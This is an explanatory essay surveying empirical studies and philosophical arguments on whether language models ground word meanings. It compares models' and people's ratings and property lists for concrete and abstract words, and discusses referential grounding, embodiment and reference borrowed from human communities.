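GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on the text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM mostly for features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Training on images may have helped, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not published. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o, which can take images as input, matched people's ratings of how strongly words relate to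 each sense no better than GPT-4 did.

### Words that children learn early

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hiromichi Hagihara and Kazuki Miyazawa used similar methods on 695 words from the CDI checklist. They had two versions of GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 rate each word on 21 features. All four models' ratings correlated strongly with people's (above 0.82) for concreteness, how easily a word brings an image to mind, and how easily a person can physically interact with the thing it names. The correlations were much weaker for arousal (below 0.45) and for iconicity, which is how much a word sounds like what it means.

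The models matched people's ratings least well on grammatical words, which include many of the first abstract words children say. People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models gave nearly all such words a low rating. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that this may be because the models have no body. That is plausible for "in", which a child can learn by putting things in boxes. But the models may instead have applied the rule that grammatical words are abstract, which they could have learned from linguistics textbooks.

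Researchers would like to use such ratings to study how children learn words, but the results can be misleading. Words that people associate with babies tend to be learned earlier (a correlation of −0.29 with age of acquisition), but the correlation was much stronger with GPT-4o's ratings (−0.52). People's arousal ratings had almost no relation to age of acquisition (−0.03), but the correlation was −0.25 with GPT-4o's ratings and +0.25 with those of its smaller version, so researchers using different models could have reached opposite conclusions. Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that noise in the human ratings could explain some of the stronger links, but it would not explain a change of direction.

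In the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), Hagihara attributes language models' successes to people implicitly encoding information about the world into language. This seems right for concreteness. *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the tool's ratings of single English words and people's. However, the concreteness of the word "cup" is a small part of what there is to know about cups.

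### Listing what comes to mind

When researchers ask a model to rate a word, they name the feature it should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models bring up without such a hint. They repeated Harpaintner's study, in which Germans listed whatever came to mind for each abstract noun. They used 21 models and English translations of 293 of the nouns. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026.

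The instructions used the "sympathy" example described earlier. Its four answers ("hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun") are each of a different type, so each type makes up 25% of the list. Each model produced ten such lists for every noun, and another AI model sorted the answers by type. Averaging the ten lists gives four percentages for each noun, which the researchers could compare with those from ten people.

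The comparison runs across nouns, one type of answer at a time. The table shows invented percentages of inner states for four words:

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nightmare | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| sympathy | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| fitness | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| theory | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Average | 35% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Correlation with people | | 1 | 0 |

Inner states appear in Model A's answers half as often as in people's, but its correlation is perfect because they appear for the same words. In Model B's answers, they appear as often as in people's on average, but for the wrong words, so its correlation is zero. Chlapanis and colleagues calculated this correlation for each of the four types of answer and averaged the results.

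The real models differed from people in both ways. They mentioned far fewer inner states and many more verbal associations, and their correlations were low:

| | Perception and action | Inner states | Social | Verbal associations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 33% | 8% | 26% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 14% | 11% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 14% | 8% | 48% | 0.26 |
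| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 8% | 9% | 48% | 0.26 |

The models gave about as large a share of answers involving perception and action as people did, but often for different nouns (correlations of 0.20 to 0.33 for these three models). The highest average correlation of any model was 0.375, for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models did no better than small ones. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

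Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. This ceiling is probably too high, because only ten people answered for each noun and the researchers had to estimate the ceiling from published averages. In a second experiment, about 30 people answered for each word, and the researchers calculated a ceiling of 0.92 from individual answers. By the standard reliability formula, that ceiling would have been only about 0.80 with ten people per word, which is still more than twice the best model's score.

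The second experiment copied a study in which people gave five clues so that a partner could guess a word. They were instructed not to list things that merely came to mind, which is nearly the opposite of the first experiment's instructions. The result was similar, with a best correlation of 0.37 for 235 abstract words, so a habit of free association cannot be the whole explanation.

This experiment also included 119 concrete words, for which the models' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, well below the ceiling of 0.92. The models did worse on abstract words, but they also did not list properties of concrete words the way people do. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

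### The same models did much better at rating

Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, taste or smell, emotion, morality and time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. The same model had scored 0.28 when listing properties.

Larger models were better at rating, especially on the senses. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 in its smallest version and 0.70 in its largest, and several commercial models exceeded 0.85. Much of the gap that Xu and colleagues found for the senses therefore seems to have closed, although the two studies used different questions. The models were still weak on movement, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. However, these scores come from a single question about self-motion, which the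 models may have interpreted differently from people.

Because only the rating task included concrete words, the researchers also compared the two tasks on 93 words that appeared in both, using only the types of content both tasks shared. The models averaged 0.58 for rating and 0.31 for listing, so the choice of words does not explain the difference.

The two main studies seem to conflict on emotion. Xu and colleagues found that models fell short on the senses and movement but did well on emotional features such as valence. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) also reports close agreement on emotion. In the listing task, however, models left out emotion and other inner states. A model can rate "grief" as highly emotional and then describe it with "funeral", "black", "loss" and "widow". How well a model matches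 people depends at least as much on the task as on whether a word is concrete or abstract.

One possible reason is that a model's knowledge of a word is less unified than a person's. The blog post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* discusses a 2023 study by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, who compared people and models on tools and reptiles. They suggested that people use a common core of knowledge in many tasks, whereas a model such as GPT-3 builds its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so changing the question would in effect change the model's representation. The post attributes the human core to bodily experience of concrete things. However, models did better on concrete words in the clue-giving experiment, whereas they should fall furthest short on those words if bodily experience were the main difference.

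There is also evidence that models have something like a stable core. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models infer concepts from definitions. The models' internal representations converged on a structure that did not depend on context and that predicted people's judgements well. A simpler explanation of the puzzle is that listing and rating measure different things. Listing shows what comes to mind, so a person may leave "sad" off a list for "grief" while still knowing that grief is sad.

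### Chat training and answering style

Companies train chat models to give answers that users find helpful, which may make the models mention feelings less often. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small chat models with their base versions, which had not had this training. With the same instructions and examples, the correlation was 0.45 for the base version of Qwen3 8B and 0.36 for the chat version, and 0.41 and 0.37 for those of Gemma 3 4B. The base versions also mentioned more inner states, about 23% compared with 17%, but they produced at least as many verbal associations.

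Chat training is therefore part of the explanation, and the limit of about 0.38 applies only to chat models. How much chat training explains is uncertain, because the models without it needed three worked examples to do the task, and the choice of examples affected their answers. Companies also do not release their strongest models without chat training, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on them.

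The researchers also varied the instructions. Asking for 8 or 12 properties instead of 4 hardly increased the share of inner states, although Claude Opus 4.6's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35 when it was asked for 12. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude's correlation to 0.34 and Gemini's to 0.30, but made no difference for GPT-5.4. Telling them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made all three worse. Ten lists from one model might vary less than lists from ten people, so the researchers also pooled the answers of all 21 models, which gave a correlation of only 0.39.

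Differences between the human study and the version run on models may account for some of the gap. The people answered in German, and one of their examples, "hallucination" with answers such as "loud" and "colourful", may have encouraged them to think of the senses. Different coders also sorted the human and model answers. When two of the researchers sorted some of the model answers by hand, the correlations barely changed, but the two researchers agreed on only 69% of the answers. A better comparison would use new answers from English speakers and have the same coders sort them together with the models' answers, without knowing which were which.

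### Asking a model about a body

Many rating questions ask how the rater experiences something, which is a problem when the rater is a language model. When Xu and colleagues gave models the original Lancaster instructions, the models replied that they had no body and could not sense or move, so the researchers asked instead how far "human beings" experience each thing. This is a fair question for a system without a body, but it tests what the model knows about people and so differs slightly from the question the human raters answered.

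The instructions for human raters also included pictures of the five body parts, which Xu and colleagues replaced with descriptions. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) left out the body-part ratings for this reason. Some of the poor results for movement may come from the unfamiliar questions, since even people may find it hard to say how much they experience "flower" with the torso. When Xu and colleagues used a different set of ratings, about grasping, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for action with the hand or arm, so GPT-4 evidently captured a good deal about what people can do with their hands.

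If models have the knowledge but use the rating scale badly, a little training on human ratings should help. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some words and tested it on others. They measured whether words that people gave similar sensory and motor ratings also got similar ratings from the model. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned something more general than a list of English ratings.

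This training gave the model human ratings but no bodily experience. The model could apply what it learned to new words, which suggests that it already encoded which words were alike and had to learn how that likeness relates to the senses. But when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead, its ratings improved very little, so the successful training probably taught it partly how to do the rating task. It would be interesting to see whether a model trained on ratings also lists properties more as people do.

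Learning from images does not necessarily help models match people. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen3 models with versions that can also process images. The text-only versions did better at rating, with correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller. The versions may differ in other ways, so this does not show that images do harm, but it makes the benefit Xu and colleagues inferred from GPT-4 less certain.

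### Looking inside the models

A model's output may not reveal everything it represents, so Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break this activity into many features, each active for relatively few inputs. Researchers can then look for, for example, a feature that responds mainly to emotion words.

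The researchers first collected 425 nouns that people rate as strongly sensory or motor, emotional, social, or abstract. For each noun, an AI model wrote ten sentences, like simple riddles, that ended with the noun. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the model would have supplied it. A feature became a candidate if it was reliably active for at least five nouns of one kind. They then checked whether the candidates' activity on the words from the rating task followed people's ratings.

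For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. These dimensions included the senses, even though these two models' own ratings for the senses were poor. The models therefore seem to contain information that they don't use when asked for a rating. The correlations were lower for space, quantity and time.

The researchers also turned up some features while the smaller model listed properties. Turning up the feature for inner states raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 percentage points, and turning up the social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect what the model writes. It does not show that the model would list feelings for the same words as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues regard the whole analysis as exploratory because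 both models come from one family.

It is also unclear what these features represent. One feature that matched people's sensory ratings responded mainly to edible foods. Such a feature will match taste ratings fairly well because foods have tastes, but a model could acquire it by learning which words occur in recipes. Barsalou's theory requires a partial re-enactment of tasting, and a feature that groups food words is not evidence of re-enactment.

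## Does an artificial agent need a body to mean what it says?

A language model may produce the sentence "the cup is on the table" and rate the word "cup" exactly as people do. It would still be an open question whether the word refers to cups, whether the model understands it as a person does, and whether the model has any experiences at all. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics often merge separate objections into one broad claim that language models understand nothing.

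An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them calls an elm a beech, they have said something false. Their word "beech" must therefore refer to beeches, even though they know almost nothing about them. A hungry newborn presumably has experiences but no words that could refer to anything. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) admits that nobody can explain why a robot that could do everything people do would also need to feel anything.

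Some theorists connect the question of whether a machine's words have meaning to the question of whether it has experiences, but they need an extra premise. Harnad thinks that understanding a sentence partly consists of what it feels like to understand it. On that view, a machine without experiences would not fully understand anything, but its words might still refer to things.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

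*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

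Small talk goes well. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it reuses an old reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot help. According to Bender and Koller, its earlier replies made sense only because the islander assumed they came from someone who meant something by them.

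Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives forms and nothing else.
3. Forms do not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore, a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what expressions mean.

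The dispute is mainly about the third premise, and the octopus story supports it less well now than it did in 2020. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, models often gave plausible answers to such questions, as the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail because people always have new things to say and it could not memorise a reply to each, but language models evidently can answer new questions without doing so.

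The more basic objection is that an octopus that answered perfectly might still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Such a model could not count the jumping dogs in a picture.

Text seems to help connect words to things more than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study of 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images. Their internal representations were similar enough in structure that a simple mathematical mapping could convert one kind to the other. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, and it then produced suitable codes for other names. But a colour code is itself a string of symbols, and researchers normally need some matched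 examples to fit a mapping. Text may therefore provide most of what a learner needs to connect "coconut" with coconuts, but something else has to provide the rest.

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn from text alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer programs paired with examples of their expected output. Many current models also learn from images, so the argument in its original form does not apply to them.

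### Harnad on language models

Harnad's objection, which he develops in a dialogue with GPT-4, extends his dictionary argument:

1. Definitions can ground new words only for a learner who has grounded some words directly, through their own ability to recognise and interact with the things those words refer to.
2. A model trained only on text has no such ability for any word.
3. Therefore, none of its words are grounded, and definitions cannot ground any more.

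On this view a language model is like a dictionary. A reader who knows enough other words can learn a new one from it, but that does not ground the model's own words. Harnad does not think abstract words are a special problem. A person can learn "democracy" from a definition if the words in it are already grounded, and a text-only model lacks grounding for "democracy" for the same reason it lacks grounding for "cat".

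He makes an exception for grammatical words such as "if", which refer to nothing and which a learner can pick up from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with him about nearly everything else here, but they also think that a model's representation of "and" may be as meaningful as it could be, because the word's meaning lies entirely in how it links statements. Both sides therefore think text is enough for some of the most abstract words in the language.

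Harnad's first premise, that a system that uses the word "cup" must itself be able to recognise cups, is the one to question. His critics think that other people's contact with cups may be enough. Harnad is more flexible about what kind of body a machine would need. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says it is unclear how many senses are required, and that he could believe a robot very unlike a person means what it says if its abilities matched a person's over a lifetime.

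### Understanding as re-enactment

An embodied theorist can argue from the constitution claim instead:

1. Understanding a word consists partly in re-enacting earlier perception, action and feeling.
2. A model trained only on text has no earlier perception, action or feeling to re-enact.
3. Therefore, such a model does not understand words as people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect. A defender of that premise can say that people born blind understand "red" by re-enacting something other than its appearance, such as warmth. That reply would not apply to a text-only model, which has no other experience to re-enact.

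Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether the model's words refer. It also matters how strictly we read "as people do". *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree. It assumes that models combining text with other kinds of input have a shallow understanding, and it defines deep understanding as human-like. A machine that worked very differently from a person would then lack deep understanding however well it used words, so we could infer little from that lack about what the machine could not do.

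### Borrowing reference from other people

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply only to the claim about reference. They imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete (Gödel proved this). When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though he has never met Peano, believes nothing substantial and true about him, and could not tell him from Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

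A model trained on the same sentence is in Luke's position if it belongs to that community. Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether it does belong, and they do not claim to have settled it.

Mandelkern and Linzen's account works well for "cup". The word's history in the training text goes back to people who drank from cups, and this history could fix its reference even if the model could never pick one out. "Justice" is harder because there was no object to name, and no expert can settle disputed cases the way a botanist can tell an elm from a beech. But people have the same problem, so if "justice" refers to something when a person uses it, the account gives no special reason to deny that it does when a model uses it. A model's words may have less definite reference because it learns from the writing of many communities, though Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people's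 words have a milder form of this problem.

One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so Luke's ignorance does not show that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. They think young children have such intentions but leave open whether models can have them.

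Harnad's argument suggests another objection. Luke already knows thousands of words, including "proved", and many of them are grounded in his own experience. One word can refer without such experience, but it doesn't follow that all of a speaker's words can at once. To address this, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. They say most people would accept that Izzy could refer to Peano if he learned to write sensible messages.

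Izzy is the right kind of case, but the story assumes he could learn to write, which is part of what Harnad would doubt. Izzy also has a living body and can presumably feel hunger or discomfort. His message "Get me out of here!" is convincing partly because we imagine someone who wants to leave.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that much of the disagreement comes from using "grounding" for five different things:

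| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Cup" and actual cups |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Cup" and a memory of gripping one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup" and "saucer" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what one of them said | Checking which cup someone wants |
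| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Cup" and a database entry about cups |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding can explain how a system's states come to be about the world. The other four kinds of grounding it discusses (sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) connect representations with more representations. For example, a memory of gripping a cup is itself a representation, so something still has to explain why it is about a cup.

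To separate sensorimotor from referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and every movement they make. A network trained to predict these recordings would link "cup" closely with sights and grips, but like a language model, it would have received only data that people produced through their own dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree.

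The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks adding pictures is enough. It is less of a problem for Harnad, who requires an ability to recognise and handle actual cups, which the network would also lack.

### Can training connect a model to the world?

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, published February 2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. It must also have survived some process of selection, such as evolution or training, because carrying that information was useful. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but that is not its function, so it cannot misrepresent anything.

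They think language models meet the first condition because the people who wrote the training text had seen cups. Most people know about enriched uranium only through others, yet they can think and talk about it. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the further training that companies give chat models. Workers rank several answers to the same question, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the chat model. This training tends to preserve internal states that help produce true answers. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains, since a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board.

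Suppose an internal state helps a language model answer that a cup with no bottom will not hold tea. Raters reward the answer because it is true, so training preserves the state. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this selection process depends on the raters for its connection to the world. Theories that explain meaning through selection were developed for animals, whose internal states evolved to help them find food and escape danger, whereas selection in a language model rewards suitable language.

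The objection has some force because if all the raters believed something false about cups, training would favour the false answer. The model's states therefore seem to track what raters accept, which usually but not always matches the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a pupil whose teacher is wrong about uranium still has beliefs about uranium. The problem is greater for "justice", because raters can reward a verdict they consider fair but cannot check its fairness as they could check whether a cup leaks. It would be hard to tell whether the model's state was about justice or about the raters' opinions of it.

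*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes the middle position that if a language model's words refer at all, their reference derives from human dealings with the world as recorded in language. The model would then depend on other people's accounts of the world, as a reader does, rather than on its own observation. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably not object, because in their view the question is whether the connection to the world exists, and a connection that depends on other people can still be real.

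The objection about raters is much weaker when success depends on physical results. If a robot closes its gripper too early, it drops the cup whatever anyone believes. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models trained on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. Attaching a language model to a robot just to translate commands would add nothing to the model's grounding. So their theory may not require a body, but a body that takes part in training seems to be among the best ways of satisfying it.

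They also raise the possibility that a model's training differs so much from a child's experience that its internal states might be about features of the world that match no human concept. The state behind its word "cup" could then have content without being about cups.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend the claim in the title, which concerns intelligence rather than word meaning. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as tying symbols consistently to things outside the symbols. They say an intelligent agent has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models can predict text without it, but that the other three need feedback from an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital.

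Their example is a language model that works on the internet, keeps files as a memory and writes its own tools. It must earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code repairs, compare what each kind of work earns, and do more of whatever pays best. A human helper carries out instructions but contributes no ideas.

Such an agent could plausibly understand the word "file", because it could create, open and delete files. The case for its understanding "cup" would be weaker, since it would encounter cups only in pictures and descriptions. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system can learn about gravity from images alone, but they concede that having a body makes physical knowledge far easier to acquire and may be the only practical way to do so.

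"Justice" might be easier for this agent than "cup". A customer could accept the agent's work and then refuse to pay, an unfair exchange that would set back the agent's goal. The agent could then have more direct contact with injustice than with cups, the reverse of what we would expect from concreteness ratings. But a child who gets two cookies while another gets three also feels wronged. Ma and Narayanan leave feeling and consciousness out of their definition of intelligence, so we cannot tell from their argument whether that feeling affects what "justice" means.

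Much also depends on how Ma and Narayanan define a body. The simulated robots in Okinawa have no physical presence, yet they see, touch and push objects in their simulated world. An embodied theorist could count them as having bodies and accept much of the argument. Ma and Narayanan also take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning, so their conclusion offers little direct support to those who think it can.

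### What can the evidence from children add?

A correspondent of Harnad's suggested that language models are grounded through other people's experience, as a blind person's knowledge of the visual world is. Blind adults' knowledge of colour gives this some support. Harnad replies in *Vector Grounding?* that blind people, and even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, understand what others tell them by connecting it with their own direct experience.

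Harnad seems right that the comparison between a blind child and a model trained only on text fails because the child has a body, other senses and needs, and the model has none of these. Children who have never grasped or walked can still see and feel. Because each group of children lacks only some kinds of experience, studies of them cannot test whether a learner needs at least some experience.

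Bender and Koller cite other evidence from children for the opposite view. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new name from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that we should not expect machines to do so.

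But all these children had bodies, and the television programmes presumably showed many of the things people were talking about. The children lacked someone to interact with. The findings therefore suggest that conversation partners are important, but provide little evidence about whether a body is needed. Chat models have partners of a sort, since people question them, correct them and rate their answers, although a conversation does not by itself change a model's stored knowledge. The children had also heard very little German or Mandarin compared with the amount of text used to train a model, so their failure may not show what a machine could learn.

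Needs may be a more important difference between children and artificial agents than any missing sense. A thirsty child wants what is in the cup, and a child who gets fewer cookies wants another. Cojocariu holds that grounding depends on encounters with the world that matter to an organism. If so, a camera would not be enough to ground a language model's words, and a robot arm might not be either. Research on children can't easily test this, because every child has needs. It also can't show whether meaning requires experiences, because the children in these studies differ in what they can see, hear or do, but nobody doubts that they all have experiences.
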